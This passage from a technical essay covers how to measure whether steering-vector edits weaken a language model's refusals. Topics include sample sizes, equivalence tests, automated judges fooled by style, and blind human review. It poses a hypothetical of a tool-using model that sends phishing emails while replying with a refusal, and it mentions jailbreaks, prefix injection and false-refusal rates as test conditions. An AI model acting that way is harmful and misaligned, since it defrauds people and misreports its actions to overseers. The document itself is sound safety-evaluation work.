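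A model with tools can do harm even when its reply to the user is harmless. Suppose a model with access to e-mail is asked to trick bank customers into giving up their passwords. It might send the messages and then reply, "I can't help with that." A judge that reads only the reply would count this as a refusal. The test should therefore use dummy tools that record every call, and count harmful calls as failures even if the reply is a refusal. It should also include harmless tasks that sound risky, such as deleting a folder of temporary files. This test is most important for edits that push the model towards JSON, since many systems use JSON for tool calls.

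### How many prompts?

If an edited model refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test, its true unsafe-answer rate could still be about 3%. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent requests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The test rules out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 requests without a failure, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

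Small increases are harder to detect. Suppose an edit raises the rate from 2% to 4%, about as much as the conciseness vector did on direct requests. If each model answers a separate set of prompts, the number needed per model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04, n is about 1,140. With only 100 prompts per model, the same approximation gives about a one in eight chance of detecting it.

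Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and giving both models the same prompts removes that variation from the comparison. Only requests that one model refuses and the other doesn't provide evidence about the change. The table shows how many prompts are needed to detect the same rise from 2% to 4%, depending on how many answers change in each direction.

| Safe answers that become unsafe | Unsafe answers that become safe | Prompts needed |
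|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0% | 390 |
| 3.0% | 1.0% | 780 |
| 3.9% | 1.9% | 1,140 |

In the last row, the two models' failures are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of requests needed. In the first row, the edited model fails on every request the unedited one failed on, plus some new ones, and pairing cuts the number needed by about two thirds. Even then, an exact test requires at least six changed answers, all in the same direction, because five could all change in the same direction by chance slightly more than 5% of the time.

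Some answers change without any edit, because text generation is usually partly random. Xu and Sheng, for example, used a temperature of 0.6, which allows such variation. The second run of the unedited model measures this variation. Generating several answers per request gives a steadier estimate, but it doesn't replace testing new requests.

A large total can conceal a small sample in other ways. Goyal and Daumé's 25 jailbreaks and 100 harmful requests, for example, made 2,500 tests. If a model fails on a request under one jailbreak, it is more likely to fail on it under another. When each request appears m times and its results have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is roughly

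n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With a hypothetical ρ of 0.2, the 2,500 tests provide about as much information as 430 independent tests. Any conclusion about jailbreaks in general also rests on only 25 examples.

False refusals raise the same problem. Li and Kasneci count a partial refusal as half a refusal, so a false refusal rate of 0.5% on 100 everyday instructions means one partial refusal. The conciseness vector's apparent improvement from 0.5% to zero could come from a change in a single answer.

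### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A test with too few prompts will often find no significant difference, even when an edit does harm. Goyal and Daumé describe most of the changes in safety on direct requests as small and insignificant. In one of these, Llama-3.1-8B's safety score fell from 0.97 to 0.93, so harmfulness on their scale more than doubled, from 0.03 to 0.07.

Suppose two models each answer 100 separate requests, and 3% of one model's answers and 7% of the other's are unsafe. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about −2 to +10 percentage points, which is consistent with no increase but also with a tripling or quadrupling of the unsafe rate.

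An equivalence test requires evidence that the edit made little difference. The developer states a margin, such as 2 points, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out a larger change in either direction. For unsafe answers, only an increase matters, so the developer can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only the upper end of the confidence interval.

Suppose the edit has no overall effect, but 1% of answers change from safe to unsafe and another 1% change back. With paired prompts, a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success, the required number is approximately

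n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × 0.02 / margin²

That is about 310 prompts for a margin of 2 points and 1,240 for a margin of 1 point. On direct requests, where the unedited model might fail 2% of the time, a 2-point margin would allow that rate to double, so 1 point is more sensible. Jailbreak tests may need a wider margin because more answers change. If 10% of answers changed in each direction, even a 3-point margin would require about 1,370 prompts.

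The edit should pass in every condition that the claim covers. This rule also addresses one problem with running many tests. A researcher who looks for harm in seven conditions at six multipliers makes 42 comparisons, and at the 5% level a harmless edit would appear harmful in about two of them by chance. When an edit must pass every test, adding tests makes a false claim of safety less likely, but it also makes a harmless edit more likely to fail.

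### When the style misleads the judge

The edit changes the wording that automated judges rely on, so they can overcount or undercount refusals. For example, a judge that counts refusal phrases could record "No. That would be fraud" as compliance.

StrongREJECT's score has the opposite problem, because shorter answers can lower it. Suppose an unedited model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests in full detail, and each answer scores 1. The edited model answers 14, but its short answers get 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, so each scores 0.625. The average falls from 0.10 to 0.0875, although the edited model refuses fewer requests. Shorter instructions may be less useful to a criminal, so the lower score may be partly justified. The developer should report separately how often the model helped and how much help it gave.

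This might affect Li and Kasneci's result for conciseness, since they used StrongREJECT's judge. Yes-or-no verdicts on one answer to each of 100 requests would give whole percentages, but their rates include 2.4% and 44.4%, so they may have averaged graded scores or used several answers to each request. If they averaged graded scores, the eight-point rise could understate how many more requests the model answered.

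Apologies influence more capable judges too. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added a refusing apology to the start of answers to safety-related prompts, then asked judges whether the original or the edited version was safer, with ties allowed. The correct verdict was a tie, because the rest of the answer was unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the apology more often than the original, by 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o did so by 83. Command R Plus was close to neutral, and Command R preferred the original by 49 points.

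The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding the apology to one model's answers shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 13 points in that model's favour. A judge with this bias would rate a model's answers worse after an edit removed the apologies, even if nothing else about the answers changed. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

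Length alone mattered less. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model lengthen answers without changing their meaning, verdicts between two models moved by less than 2.5 points. Scores that reward detail are therefore a greater danger for an edit that makes answers concise than a general preference for long text.

### What a judge's errors can do to the result

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured how style affects judges built specifically for safety. The researchers took 100 of JailbreakBench's human-labelled answers, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. People who labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels gave the same label at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had barely affected how harmful the answers were.

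The automated judges were less consistent. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the unsafe answers in their original form and 36% when they read like stories. Its false alarms on safe answers fell from 22% to 14%. With only 50 unsafe answers, the rise in misses amounts to 12 answers, but that is enough to reverse the result of a safety test. If t is the true unsafe-answer rate, m the share of unsafe answers that the judge misses and f its false alarm rate, the measured rate is

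t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

Suppose the unedited model's true rate is 10%, and an edit towards storytelling doubles it to 20%. With the error rates above, the judge would report

0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.22 = 28.6% before the edit

0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.14 = 24.0% after it

The model has become twice as likely to give an unsafe answer, yet the measured rate has fallen. Larger samples would only make the wrong figures more precise.

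Before the main study, developers can check for this problem by rewriting JailbreakBench's labelled answers in the style of the edit, then choose a judge whose errors change little. In Eiras and colleagues' tests, LLaMA Guard 3 missed 4% of the original unsafe answers and 2% of the story versions, but its false alarms rose from 12% to 18%. Bullet points slightly improved all four judges' accuracy, so a judge can be reliable for one style edit and unreliable for another.

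General-purpose judges can also miss compliance. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, when prompted to choose among four labels, tended to label compliant answers as evasive. It recommends counting how often a judge uses each label. This needs no human labelling and would reveal a judge that never labels an answer compliant and therefore cannot detect lost refusals.

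Telling an LLM judge to ignore missing disclaimers might have little effect. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the prompt's definition of safety differed from the one they had learned. Judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) disagreed even when the rubric addressed disclaimers directly, giving different scores for whether the same answers contained enough warnings.

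Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels of several judges agreed better with people than single judges did and were less sensitive to superficial wording, but even the best panels were affected by it. Asking one judge several times is a weaker check. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* used three versions of a judging prompt with the same model, and warns that all three may share the same errors.

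### Blind human checks and matched lengths

People should check every request on which the automated judge gave the two models different verdicts, because those requests determine the measured change. They should also check a random sample of the rest, in case the judge made the same mistake about both models.

The raters should not know which model wrote an answer. Even if the model's name is hidden, they could soon guess that the short answers come from the edited one. Mixing in answers from the unedited model prompted to be brief makes that guess less reliable. Alternatively, a separate model could rewrite all the answers in one neutral style, as Eiras and colleagues did with their three styles. Raters would then check a sample against the originals to make sure the rewriting had not removed or added harmful details.

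High agreement between people and a judge can be misleading when nearly all the answers are of one kind. Li and Kasneci compared their judge of needless refusals with a human's labels on 250 answers, and the two agreed on 248. That is 99.2%, but most of the answers were presumably compliant, and a judge that labelled everything compliant would also have scored well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

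κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce 97% agreement, then 99.2% agreement gives a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A sample chosen to include many refusals and unsafe answers would test the judge better.

When a score rewards detail, the developer can compare the edited model's harmful answers with equally long ones from the prompted model. If the edited model's answers are more harmful, length can't explain the difference. The benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 similarly introduced length-controlled win rates to reduce the judges' preference for long answers, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation.

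Adjusting the scores statistically for length is riskier. The edit shortens the answers, so the adjustment could hide a real reduction in how much they help. It could also compare short answers with long answers to quite different requests. The developer should publish the unadjusted scores alongside any adjusted ones.

### What activations can reveal before the tests

Running all these tests on dozens of candidate vectors would take a lot of time and compute. The developer can decide which vectors to test first by computing the cosine between each one and the refusal direction, which is quick and doesn't need a judge. Suppose ten sets of prompts produce ten "concise" vectors that shorten answers equally well. Those with strongly negative cosines are poor candidates, so the developer can test the others first.

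However, a cosine near zero does not show that a vector is safe. The hedging feature in *The Rogue Scalpel* weakened refusals despite almost no overlap, and in Li and colleagues' smallest model the cosine was a poor predictor of harm under prefix injection. Before using the cosine to screen vectors, a developer should check that it predicts the results of safety tests on the same model.

The probability that the model opens with a refusal is a more direct measure, and it can reveal a change before any answers in a small test become unsafe. If an edit lowers that probability from 99.9% to 97% on every harmful request, a test of 30 requests has about a 40% chance of showing no change in the answers, but the drop in probability is visible on each request.

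This measure is also sensitive to style, because a list of refusal tokens taken from the unedited model, like Li and Kasneci's, may not fit the edited one. If the edited model starts with "No" instead of "sorry", the probability of the listed tokens falls even though the model still refuses, so the developer would need to add refusals in the new style to the list. Checking only the first four tokens, as Li and Kasneci did, would also miss cases where the model declines at first and then gives the instructions anyway.
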